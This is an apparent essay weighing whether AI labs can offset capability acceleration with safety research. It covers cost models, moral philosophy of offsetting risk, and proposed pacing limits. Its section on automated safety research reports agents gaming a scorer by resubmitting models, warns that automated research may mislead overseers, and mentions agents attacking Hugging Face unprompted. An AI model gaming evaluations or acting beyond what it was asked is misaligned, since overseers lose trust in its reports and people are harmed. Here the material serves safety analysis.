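The valuations are much higher than Dickens assumed and the shares raised are at or below the bottom of his range, so the errors roughly cancel. The valuation drops out anyway, because multiplying the first two rows gives the money a company raised divided by its revenue. That ratio is an average, and an extra dollar of revenue might attract more or less investment than average. The model also leaves out the subscription dollar itself, which the company can spend too. Including it would roughly double or triple the extra spending.

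If frontier spending rises from $66 billion to $300 billion and nothing else changes, the mean falls from 87 cents to 19 cents and the median from 6 cents to just over 1 cent. A subscriber who owed $209 a year would owe $46.

Strangely, this means each customer owes less as the industry grows. The model divides a fixed total cost among all the dollars labs spend, so if every lab doubled its spending, everyone's rate would halve.

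The total cost of offsetting acceleration has probably gone up. Acceleration is harmful because it leaves less time for safety research, and an industry that spends 4.5 times as much probably leaves less time and also produces more models to test. A fixed total would make sense if safety were a single research problem whose solution protected every model. Some safety research is a bit like that, since a method for catching deceptive models costs about the same to invent however many models there are. If the total cost went up as fast as spending did, the rates are still 87 cents and 6 cents.

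Dickens based the total on the size of the safety budget, which can also be updated. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These sums count some money twice and include some work on other catastrophic risks, but they are far above the $30 million to $100 million that Dickens assumed. Ten to 100 times the 2026 figure is $18.5 billion to $185 billion. At OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of extra spending, a subscriber would then owe between 4 and 74 cents per dollar.

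But this version has its own problem, because every donation to AI safety makes the next offset more expensive. If Dickens's original total was right, existing donations should instead count towards it. At the low end of $0.3 billion, they would already cover the whole industry's offset six times over. Few people who worry about AI would accept that, which is a reason to doubt the low end.

The forum commenter who suggested $10 a year also proposed the rule that equal percentage increases in safety and capability spending cancel out. Under that rule, with $1.85 billion of safety donations and $300 billion of AI spending, offsetting an extra dollar of AI spending would take 0.6 cents of safety donations. Dickens's assumptions require 10 to 100 times as much. The commenter's rule also makes offsets cheapest when safety is most neglected, so if nobody spent anything on safety, offsetting any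 amount of capability research would cost nothing.

### What one lab would owe

The same model can be used to estimate how much a single lab owes. If frontier spending totals $300 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic each account for roughly a quarter of it. On Dickens's original assumptions, a lab with that share owes a quarter of $0.3 billion to $10 billion, or $75 million to $2.5 billion a year. If the total grows with the safety budget, the lab owes between $4.6 billion and $46 billion.

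By the estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety research used roughly $390 million of compute in the first half of 2026, or about $780 million a year. If 22 to 44 percent of that was extra, the extra compute comes to between $170 million and $340 million a year. That would cover the $75 million bill at least twice over, but only 7 to 14 percent of the $2.5 billion bill and less than 1 percent of a $46 billion bill. Including researchers' pay would raise these percentages somewhat.

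The model therefore can't show whether Anthropic is in surplus. Most of the uncertainty comes from the total cost, and Dickens wrote that he had "no clue" what it is. For the sake of the model, he also assumed that money alone could make AI safe, which he called "clearly false".

He suspected that even 100 times as much money would not be enough if it all went to alignment research. For his total, he assumed that some of the money would go to policy work, advocacy, and projects that persuade AI companies to spend more on safety. A lab that spends its safety budget only on technical research therefore can't use his figures to show that it has offset its capability acceleration. It would also have to fund people who campaign for limits on AI, possibly including limits on the lab itself.

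To compare these bills with the account in months, suppose that a lab's spending in one year brings capabilities forward by 3 months, and that a researcher-year costs $1 million including compute. Both figures are invented. At that price, $75 million pays for 75 researcher-years, or 25 for each month of acceleration, and $2.5 billion pays for 2,500, or 833 for each month. The first section's example used 20 researcher-years per month, which is slightly more favourable to the lab than even the smaller bill.

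The lab in that example needed 70 additional researcher-years to break even after corrections. At the new rates it would need between 88 and about 2,900.

### Why the last dollar buys less

Dickens's model assumes that every dollar given to AI safety does the same amount of good. In most fields the best projects get money first, so later donations buy less. A lab that owes billions has to account for this decline, though a subscriber who gives $20 can ignore it.

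Suppose that protection grows with the square root of safety spending, and that the field must spend 100 times its current budget to cancel all the harm. Protection then has to rise from 1 point to 10. The first points cost about 2 times the current budget each and the last about 20 times, with an average of 11. If everyone pays the average, the first donors pay more than five times what they should, and the last pay about half.

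Money also does little good without people to hire and organisations to fund. In 2023, a commenter on Ladish's post objected that alignment research lacked ideas, talent and infrastructure more than money. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, one of the two groups Ladish had chosen, had already commented that his organisation needed money to expand and to be sure of continuing its current programmes.

They could both be right, because a field can have good uses for another few million dollars without being able to use several billion. Small projects still run out of money. Manifund describes a fund that received 581 applications this year. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the fund's $1 million paid for only 33. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is looking for founders to start new safety organisations and offers to fund them at every stage, with potentially $200 million or more for the largest.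 Since it has to look for organisations to support, it probably has more money than it can spend well.

Pierre Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) models what could happen when OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares become easy to sell. In the base case, $6.84 billion is available for AI safety in 2028, 31 times what the field received in 2025. The field can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion (4.2 times the 2025 amount), or about 13% of what is available. It can't use the full amount until 2033, and by then about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere. A single lab that tried to offset its acceleration with $2.5 billion in 2028 would offer the field nearly three times what it could use.

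Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and it may be too pessimistic. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give twice as much in 2026 as the field could use in 2028 under the model. However, their total includes some work that Chuzeville's stricter definition excludes, and a grant does not guarantee useful research. New researchers also need training, and the field is young. A recent Anthropic study that recruited experienced safety researchers required only one year in the field, and its participants averaged two and a half years.

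### Work that takes calendar time

Extra money can't speed up some research. If a team needs to watch how an AI agent behaves over six months, ten teams can run ten such studies in six months, but they can't finish one in 18 days. Other research has to be done in sequence. Five two-month experiments that each build on the last take ten months, whether the lab spends $1 million or $1 billion.

Suppose a lab brings a dangerous capability forward from month 12 to month 9. A ten-month safety programme that would have finished in time now finishes a month late. Extra funding does almost nothing to offset this, because it can't make the programme much faster. The lab could fund other safety research that can go faster, but that research may not address the same danger.

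Governments need calendar time too. Funding ten times as many policy papers won't make a legislature pass a law ten times as fast. A lab that wants to offset acceleration would do better to fund slow work long before it expects to need the results.

### AI systems that do safety research

One reply is that AI can supply the missing researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on one chip for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the new model, and the agents shared their results before trying again.

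The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60 to 80 percent on a test would have closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents combined the shares from three to five tests so that a method got credit only if it improved the model on every test. The study rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. On all ten problems, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

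Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could pick the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans had to submit their ideas without testing them. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

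In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten problems in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours its best attempt scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

This kind of help would raise e, because a human researcher who directs a team of agents can do more in a year. The size of the increase depends on how much of the work the agents can take over. If agents cost $4 an hour and people cost $150, automating half of a $100 million research programme cuts its cost to about $51 million, and automating 90 percent cuts it to about $12 million. In both cases, the work that still needs people accounts for most of the remaining cost, and probably most of the time.

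The agents succeeded on problems that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, and that agents have no score to improve when a danger is too new or rare for anyone to have written a test. Some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, so each attempt would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that automated alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Chan and colleagues want labs to track this same imbalance.

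Automation also helps most with the safety work that labs are most likely to do anyway, because they already have commercial reasons to stop models from flattering customers, making things up or leaking private information. Cheaper fixes would increase S, but much of the increase would belong in S₀.

Automated research may also be wrong in ways nobody notices. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4 percent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. These agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could mislead people even if the AI systems don't intend to deceive. Training rewards the systems for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones people miss.

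Copies of the same model are also likely to make related mistakes. Suppose four studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, all four will be wrong in one case in 10,000. If they share a blind spot, all four could be wrong in one case in ten. A lab that trusted such studies might release a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back, which would make e negative for that research.

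Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that human researchers make hidden mistakes too. In most sciences, later experiments expose these mistakes, but in alignment they may come to light only after a lab has deployed the model. Bowkis's team sees two possible ways to train AI systems for research that people can't easily check, though neither is ready yet. One is to train the systems on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. The other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

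For now, labs could get the most from automated researchers by giving them the measurable problems and moving people to the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which humans choose what to measure, agents search for methods and humans refine the best ones. If a lab has 40 people working on measurable problems and agents can replace 30 of them, it gains 30 researchers for neglected work without hiring anyone. Their work would count as extra safety work, provided the lab doesn't move them to capability research.

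## Is it acceptable to offset a risk of catastrophe?

A lab might still do wrong even if its extra safety work lowered the risk of catastrophe by as much as its acceleration raised it. If an arsonist burns down a house with a family inside, then saves as many lives by paying for fire safety elsewhere, nobody would excuse the arson. Philosophers have asked why carbon offsets seem more acceptable, and their answers suggest what a lab would have to show to justify offsetting the risk it creates.

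### Why carbon is the easy case

The philosopher John Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, defends carbon offsetting by separating two kinds of duty. Duties of goodness are duties to make the world better. Duties of justice are owed to particular people and include not harming them, even for the greater good. A surgeon who kills a visitor and uses her organs to save five patients improves the world but wrongs the visitor. Broome thinks emitting carbon dioxide is also an injustice. By a rough estimate he cites, an average person in a rich country emits about 800 tonnes in a lifetime, which shortens other people's lives by some months in total.

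In Broome's view, offsetting meets the duty of justice because it prevents the harm. If someone adds a tonne of carbon dioxide to the air and removes another tonne at the same time, the total doesn't change, so there is no victim to compensate. He prefers this to emitting and paying damages, partly because nobody knows how much harm a tonne does, and someone who offsets only needs to know how many tonnes to remove. An AI lab has no comparable unit, so it has to estimate both the harm from its acceleration and the benefit of its safety work.

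The blogger Scott Alexander extended the idea beyond carbon in *Ethics Offsets* (2015). Tourists who want to visit a dictatorship could give its opponents enough money that the people living there would prefer both the visit and the gift to neither. Alexander found simple cases like this acceptable. He was less sure about a millionaire who gives $334,000 to charity, a hundred times the estimated cost of saving a life, and then murders someone.

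In *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), Alexander proposed that people can offset actions that merely make the world worse, but not actions that break a rule social trust depends on. For example, a power plant owner may emit a million tonnes of carbon if they prevent 1.1 million tonnes elsewhere, but nobody may spit in a stranger's face and then pay to stop other people spitting.

By this test, a lab may offset its acceleration as long as no shared rule forbids it. Few people now think capability research breaks such a rule, but some are trying to establish one. Alexander saw a similar problem with meat, since someone who eats it and donates to animal charities still makes it harder for campaigners to turn people against it. A lab that races and offsets may likewise make racing look respectable, which more safety research would not undo.

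### When do two actions cancel a risk?

Chaotic weather complicates even carbon offsetting. John, Askell and Wilkinson point out in *The Moral Inefficacy of Carbon Offsetting* that emitting carbon over the Atlantic and trapping it in the Congo Basin changes when and where storms form decades later, and so changes who lives and who dies. They conclude that carbon offsets resemble the arsonist's donation, because in both cases the people helped are not the people harmed.

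In *Do We Impose Undue Risk When We Emit and Offset?*, Barry and Cullity answer a similar objection by describing a lottery in which a ball drawn from a bag determines who will suffer some harm. Shaking the bag probably changes who suffers, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to suffer. As far as anyone can know when they act, emitting carbon and removing enough of it at the right time is like shaking the bag. Barry and Cullity claim only that this imposes no extra risk, not that it is morally unproblematic.

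In an earlier article, Barry and Cullity (2021) set out their conditions for cancelling a risk, using the example of boats on a river. Each trip releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected death downstream. A boater who also runs a machine that extracts 100 units adds no risk. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, explains several of the cases in which a boater cannot use this excuse. The last column applies the conditions to a lab.

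| Condition | A boater who fails it | What it means for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| The actions together add no risk | Releases 100 units and extracts fewer | The balance, N, must be zero or more |
| The boater did not already owe the reduction | Takes the town's money to extract 100 units, then releases 100 | Safety work that the law or a contract requires does not count |
| The reduction does not come from stopping someone else | Pays a neighbour to stay at home, then goes boating | Making rivals less dangerous does not count |
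| The same people benefit | Pollutes one river and cleans another | The work must protect the people whom acceleration endangers |

The condition about stopping someone else would weaken labs' case for offsetting the most. Anthropic's "race to the top" argument depends largely on Anthropic making other companies more careful. If a rival adopts a safeguard because Anthropic did, Anthropic has reduced a risk that the rival would have imposed, much like the boater who pays a neighbour to stay at home. On Barry and Cullity's view, that benefit, however large, cannot make Anthropic's own risk-taking permissible.

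Berkey thinks Barry and Cullity's conditions are too strict. Suppose that extracting 100 units costs $100, and the neighbour will stay at home for $50. A boater who spends $50 on the neighbour and $50 on extraction leaves 50 fewer units in the river than one who spends $100 on extraction. People downstream would much prefer that, but the conditions forbid it. Berkey would require boaters to spend at least the cost of removing all their own toxin, and to choose the mix of methods that lowers the risk most. But if no extractor exists, nobody may go boating, and a boater cannot use the neighbour's plans as an excuse.

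Under Berkey's rule, a lab would need something like an extractor, meaning research that could reliably remove the danger its own acceleration adds. If such research exists, the lab could spend what it costs and direct part of that money to making rivals safer. Without it, the lab would not be permitted to accelerate, even if rivals would soon build the same models. The rule assumes that those rivals are also acting wrongly, which a lab might deny.

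### Does safety work lower the same risk?

AI is an easier case than the two rivers in one respect. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have the same victims whichever lab caused it, so research that makes it less likely protects the people whom acceleration endangers. But acceleration may raise several dangers at once. Research that keeps a model under its owner's control does little for people whose government uses an obedient model to oppress them, so a lab could reduce the total danger and still leave those people worse off.

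Acceleration can also worsen some people's prospects by bringing a possible catastrophe forward, even if safety work keeps its probability the same. Suppose a 10 percent chance of catastrophe moves from ten years away to five. Someone with seven years to live previously faced no risk from it and now faces a 10 percent risk. They might accept that in return for better medicine, but the safety work has not offset their added risk.

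People who offset carbon can be late without doing much harm, because the emissions would otherwise stay in the air for more than 1,000 years. Barry and Cullity calculate that if offsets lag emissions by a year on average, the expected harm from a lifetime's emissions is about four hours of lost life, compared with six months for someone who never offsets. Safety work has much less room for delay. Most of the danger in Gan's main scenario comes in the final months, so a safety technique that arrives 3 months late could come too late to reduce it.

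Tank argues in *Offsetting and Past Emissions* that people should offset everything they have ever emitted, because past emissions continue to do harm. Similarly, a lab that offset this year's capability acceleration could still be obliged to offset the acceleration it caused in earlier years.

### Consent and irreversible loss

Broome thinks it is obvious that emissions are unjust partly because the victims have not consented. The people exposed to AI risk have not consented to any lab's offsetting either. In place of consent, a lab could use Alexander's test for the tourist and ask whether these people would prefer both the acceleration and the safety work to neither. Some would, such as patients waiting for a cure, but others would refuse, and a lab cannot exempt them from the risk.

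Drivers also endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what we owe to people who suffer severe harm from risky but useful activities. For driving, part of the answer is that governments set limits on behalf of the public and insurers pay the injured. A government could authorise AI development in the same way, but only on behalf of its own citizens, and nobody would be left to compensate after human extinction.

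Lab staff would die in such a catastrophe too, so the risk is shared more equally than in climate change, where rich people mostly harm poor people and future generations. The rewards are shared less equally than the risk, since founders and investors stand to gain far more than most of the people they endanger.

A lab can offset a risk of extinction in expectation, even though extinction is irreversible. If it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of extinction and removes 2, the chance stays the same. Doctors make a similar trade when they recommend an operation that could kill the patient but will probably save them. But nobody can correct a mistake about extinction afterwards, whereas a company that learns its carbon credits were worth a tenth of their face value can buy more. If the lab's safety work removed only 1 of the 2 points, the remaining point would amount to 80 million expected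 deaths among eight billion people. Sellers of carbon offsets have often overestimated the benefits, so a lab should do the safety work first and leave a wide margin for error.

In a LessWrong discussion about whether lab employees should donate to safety causes to offset their capability work, one participant denied that anyone can offset creating something that ends the world. The same person added that some harms would cost far more to offset than people who buy offsets expect to pay. The participant who had suggested the donations doubted that many people see capability work as comparable to murder, and pointed out that companies already pay for licences to cause noise and pollution.

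Taken literally, the absolute view would forbid anything that raises the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. It therefore needs a threshold, but John and colleagues argue that any threshold causes trouble. If people may offset a minor wrong, and may also offset any wrong negligibly worse than one they may already offset, then after enough small steps they may offset mass murder. John and colleagues think it more plausible to reject such offsets altogether.

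This argument does not seem decisive, because many moral limits are vague. Some driving speeds are clearly reckless, even though nobody can name the exact speed at which driving becomes reckless. It is still a good warning to labs, which release slightly more capable models every few months and could justify each small increase in risk by comparing it with the last.

Another participant in the discussion made the more practical objection that someone who works on safety at a lab and donates to similar safety work is betting twice on the same strategy. If the strategy is wrong, the job and the donation both fail. They preferred donations that hedge against harm the donor might cause. For lab staff, these might include grants to the lab's critics or to campaigns for slower development.

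### Could the lab do the good without the harm?

Foerster (2019), in *Moral Offsetting*, distinguishes between offsetting an action's wrongness, which would make the action permissible, and offsetting the blame for it. In both cases, he counts a good action as an offset only if the person could have done it without the harmful one. If rescuers have to step on someone's foot to reach five people in danger, the rescue justifies the step directly, so there is nothing to offset.

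Some lab safety work may resemble the rescue because, as Anthropic argues, it needs large models. A lab could also say that it can afford safety research only because it sells frontier models. John and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a business traveller's flight earns the money to offset the flight, but they doubt that this is offsetting and think the traveller may be choosing the lesser evil. A lab that makes either argument has to show that it could not have done the safety work with less acceleration. These arguments do not cover work that needs neither frontier models nor the lab's money.

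Several of the moral theories Foerster considers reject the offset when a lab could do the safety work without accelerating. Kant's ethics forbids treating someone merely as a means, however well one treats somebody else. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, often say that people should choose the best option available, which here would be to fund the safety work and not accelerate. A commenter on *Ethics Offsets* made the same point about travellers who will pay for an offset only if they fly, and described such a traveller as "negotiating with himself".

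Foerster notes that one kind of consequentialism does allow offsetting, because it considers what people would actually do. If a lab would not fund safety research unless it was also accelerating, then doing both may be no worse than doing neither. This reasoning lets a lab use its own unwillingness to fund safety research as an excuse for accelerating. Another commenter compared the bargain to taking hostages, since people can plan to do more harm to have something to trade away. Developers of carbon projects do much the same when they overstate what emissions would have been without the project.

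Alexander replied that if people had to do the good and also avoid the harm, they would owe their whole income to charity. He would rather limit what people owe and let them spend the rest freely, including on offsets. His argument seems reasonable for a holiday flight but much less persuasive for a lab, because a limit on how much good people must do does not permit them to endanger others.

Foerster is more open to offsetting blame. He thinks a very good action can make up for a bad one if it comes at least partly from concern for those it helps. A lab that funded safety research only to protect its reputation would not offset any blame, even if the research worked.

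### Why not simply do the most good?

Another objection follows from Broome's own figures. A person can offset a year's emissions for a few hundred dollars and so extend other people's lives by a day or two in total. The same money could cure someone of tuberculosis and extend their life by years or decades. Someone who cared only about doing good should therefore keep emitting and give the money to a tuberculosis charity.

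A lab with the same aim would choose whichever plan left the world best off. It would not need the idea of offsetting, because the harm it had done would not determine how much safety work it should fund. A lab might do more good than harm while neglecting a much better plan, or do more harm than good even though it was doing the best it could. Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic is closer to this reasoning than to offsetting, because he weighed all the good the company might do against the harm.

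Offsetting still has a purpose if people have a right not to be endangered. Barry and Cullity argue that if someone imposes a serious risk and could remove it, they cannot excuse leaving it in place by spending the money on other good causes. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) adds that an offset can take priority over a more effective charity even if it removes only some of the risks. On this view, a lab has to deal with the danger it causes before it takes credit for curing diseases, and it may have further obligations after that.

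### Does offsetting make people behave worse?

Moral licensing is psychologists' term for the tendency to behave worse after a good deed. If offsets had this effect, a lab's leaders might feel entitled to take more risk after funding safety research. Unlike risk compensation, this could happen even if the research had not made anything look safer.

The evidence for moral licensing has weakened over the past decade. *A Meta-analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, which combined 91 studies, estimated an effect of 0.31, meaning that people who had done something good behaved worse than others by about a third of a standard deviation. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) examined 217 results from 31,242 people and found a reliable licensing effect (0.25) only in studies that measured bad behaviour such as cheating. In studies that asked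 people for a small favour and then a larger one, the first good deed made the second more likely (0.44). The paper also reports that when many laboratories repeated the best-known licensing experiment, the effect shrank from 0.87 to 0.15.

*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) repeated a random selection of published experiments with samples 2.5 times as large. Licensing, in which people behave worse after doing something good, had appeared in 73 percent of the original findings but in only 8 percent of the replications. In 20 percent of the replications, people behaved better after doing something good, and the other 72 percent showed no clear effect.

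All these replications took place online, which may matter. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a newer analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 people, found an effect of 0.65 when someone was watching and 0.13 when nobody was. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced these to 0.51 and −0.01. People may take more liberties after others have seen them do good, but an unseen good deed seems to make no difference.

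Labs' public announcements of their safety work are only a weak reason to apply the larger figure to them, because the experiments tested individuals, often with small or imaginary good deeds such as recalling a time they had helped someone. A lab's decisions pass through boards, budgets and contracts, and competition may influence them far more than anyone's sense of having earned some leeway. Individual executives could still feel they had earned it. The closest evidence about companies comes from carbon markets, where firms that bought offsets showed no clear difference in climate ambition from other firms.

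## Would limits on capability work do better than offsets?

A limit on capability work lowers a lab's acceleration, A, which an offset leaves unchanged, so nobody has to know how many researcher-years of safety work cancel a month of acceleration. A limit still needs a baseline, because a lab that announces a delay may have been running late anyway. Some proposed rules limit capability research itself, while others only set how much safety work must accompany it.

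### Minimum shares, caps and a chip tax

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6 percent of its research compute in one week. A lab that uses 6 units for safety and 94 for other research could comply by moving about 27 units to safety, which would slow its capability work. It could also comply without slowing that work, by keeping all 94 units and raising safety to 47. A minimum share therefore forces a lab to slow down only if the lab can't enlarge its budget.

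The AI Futures Project's version closes that gap with a second minimum. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that labs use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for transparent safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, including capability research. By Gan's formula, a lab that cut capability research from 50 to 5 percent of its compute would need about 33 months to make progress that would otherwise take 18 months.

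"Transparent" means that the lab publishes all the code and results from that compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors then don't have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety, and a lab that used the allowance for capability research would be giving the results to its rivals. But this would speed the rivals up, so the rule could increase leakage.

Larsen and Dean propose capping capability research directly. In their hypothetical lab, capability research falls from about two-thirds of compute to a fifth, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to set up a more durable agreement. They define capability research as any work that makes models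 more capable, even if it also makes them safer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback would count towards the cap. This would give labs a good reason to choose safety work that adds little capability, but also a reason to neglect useful work that improves both safety and capability.

The economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should fund safety research. A public body could spend the money on work that labs neglect, which would help with additionality. The tax would do little to slow the labs. Under a 5 percent tax, a lab with a fixed budget would buy 4.8 percent fewer chips, which in Gan's model delays 18 months of progress by about eight days. If labs spent a hypothetical $150 billion a year on chips, the tax would raise about $7 billion, nearly four times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026 and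 probably more than the field could spend well. Gan also cites work showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk, since the most optimistic may pay and carry on.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's risk report had come close to an explicit offset claim. But in September, Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that AI's risks call for "not just investing in risk prevention, but pacing the rate of capabilities advancement".

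His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk. His plan began with embedded evaluators, followed by common limits for companies in democratic countries and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

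The sequel, published on 30 November, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, describes its five parts:

- Labs assess a frontier model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers examine models, and can block both training and release.
- Embedded evaluators work inside each lab.
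- Labs wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days.
- Labs may not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The last two would limit acceleration most directly. Suppose a lab finishes a new frontier model every three months. A 90-day wait would keep its research about one model behind. Lifland and colleagues suggest a longer wait of perhaps nine months, which would keep it three models behind.

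Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would make it use an older model about 15 percent of the time. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that the company has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns. It has paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

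Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial", as Constantin reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so such a delay could lose Anthropic a good part of its lead. If the whole delay carried through to later models, it would lower A by about 1.5 months, the same as the shortfall after corrections in the first section's invented example. The real reduction is probably smaller, because Anthropic's researchers can improve the model's design while they wait. Moving staff may matter more. Moving a capability researcher to safety adds to S, as hiring a new safety researcher does, but it also slows the lab's capability work.

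Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or expected Anthropic to do well under the rules it was proposing.

Some people would slow capability work only if they saw clear signs of danger. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a proposal from the think tank IFP, would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to shift resources to serving customers and developing new applications, or to safety and resilience research. This approach has few downsides if the danger never appears, but it depends on someone noticing in time and on nobody moving the threshold.

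### Gan's model: who should give up the compute?

A rule that requires more safety research has to take the compute from somewhere. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The model works as follows:

1. A lab uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. At full speed, it goes from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months.
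2. A regulator orders more safety research but limits the cost to customers. In the main case, they can lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that time, or about two months' worth.
3. If the compute comes from customers, they get less service, but every capability arrives on its original date.
4. If it comes from capability research, each percentage point delays the end of the period by about three days. Safety researchers have more time before each new capability, so the same compute removes 25 percent more danger. But customers wait longer for better models, and for the compute that becomes available once capability research is finished.
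5. The regulator chooses the source that removes more danger for each unit of service lost.

In the baseline, taking compute from customers removes about a third more danger per unit of lost service. The best rule gives safety research more than a third of all compute at first but only 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, partly because customers lose less early on, when the lab has less compute and weaker models to offer. This early safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

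This result favours offsetting, because most of the benefit comes without delaying any capability. But the lab in the model has to turn away customers, and it starts out doing far more safety research than any real lab is known to do. A lab that kept serving every customer and added a few safety teams could expect only a much smaller reduction.

### When capability research should pay

The answer changes if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. Taking a point of compute from capability research then slows the lab so little that it becomes the better source of compute. Anthropic may have passed that level in the first half of 2026, when at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though not all of that was capability research. In 2025 that share was at least 62 percent, just below the threshold.

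Compute for safety research should also come from capability research if customers couldn't use the compute freed when capability research ends, because a delay would then hurt them less. The same is true if most safety learning takes time rather than compute. Gan assumes that half of it would happen without any dedicated compute. If nine-tenths would, capability research is the better source no matter how much compute customers could use. People who think safety research depends on long observation and slow institutions therefore have a stronger case for limits.

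Limits also help more when society is willing to give up more. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under the best rules Gan found, starting from 75 percent.

| Services customers may lose | Only customers give up compute | Capability research may give it up too | Longest delay to any capability under the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 percent | 51 percent | 51 percent | Less than a day |
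| 34.5 percent | 36 percent | 34 percent | 1 month |
| 69.1 percent | 30 percent | 21 percent | 2.8 months |

Capability spillover is the most important uncertainty in the model. If safety research has no spillover, a regulator who fixes the shares before learning how the research works adds at most about 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, compared with an informed regulator. If there might be spillover, not knowing adds up to 5.9 points in the baseline and between 7.2 and 10.7 points in variants of the model. Safety research that also advances capability brings better models to customers sooner, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could require more safety research without customers losing more. Finding out which safety research advances capability would therefore be more valuable than finding out exactly how productive it is.

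Gan's percentages depend on assumed levels of danger. The model covers one lab and represents its rivals only by a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so the rivals can't speed up, slow down or copy anything. It also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. In a test where the danger continued, a fixed rule with the same 11.5 percent limit left the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent. Gan does not rank caps, taxes and other policies, so a government can't use the model to choose among them.

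### Objections to limits

The most common objection to limits is that foreign rivals would catch up. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a one-year delay could erase the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down too, because its companies would have less capable American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks it matters more that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

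Suppose both countries use 64 percent of their compute for capability research, and the US cuts its share to 20 percent. Together, American labs would still have almost three times as much capability compute as China. But if five labs split it equally, each would have only a little over half as much as a single Chinese project that pooled all of China's capability compute. Parrack also considers this possibility. The compute lead is a good argument that the US can tolerate some delay, but a weaker argument for a deep cut while its labs work separately.

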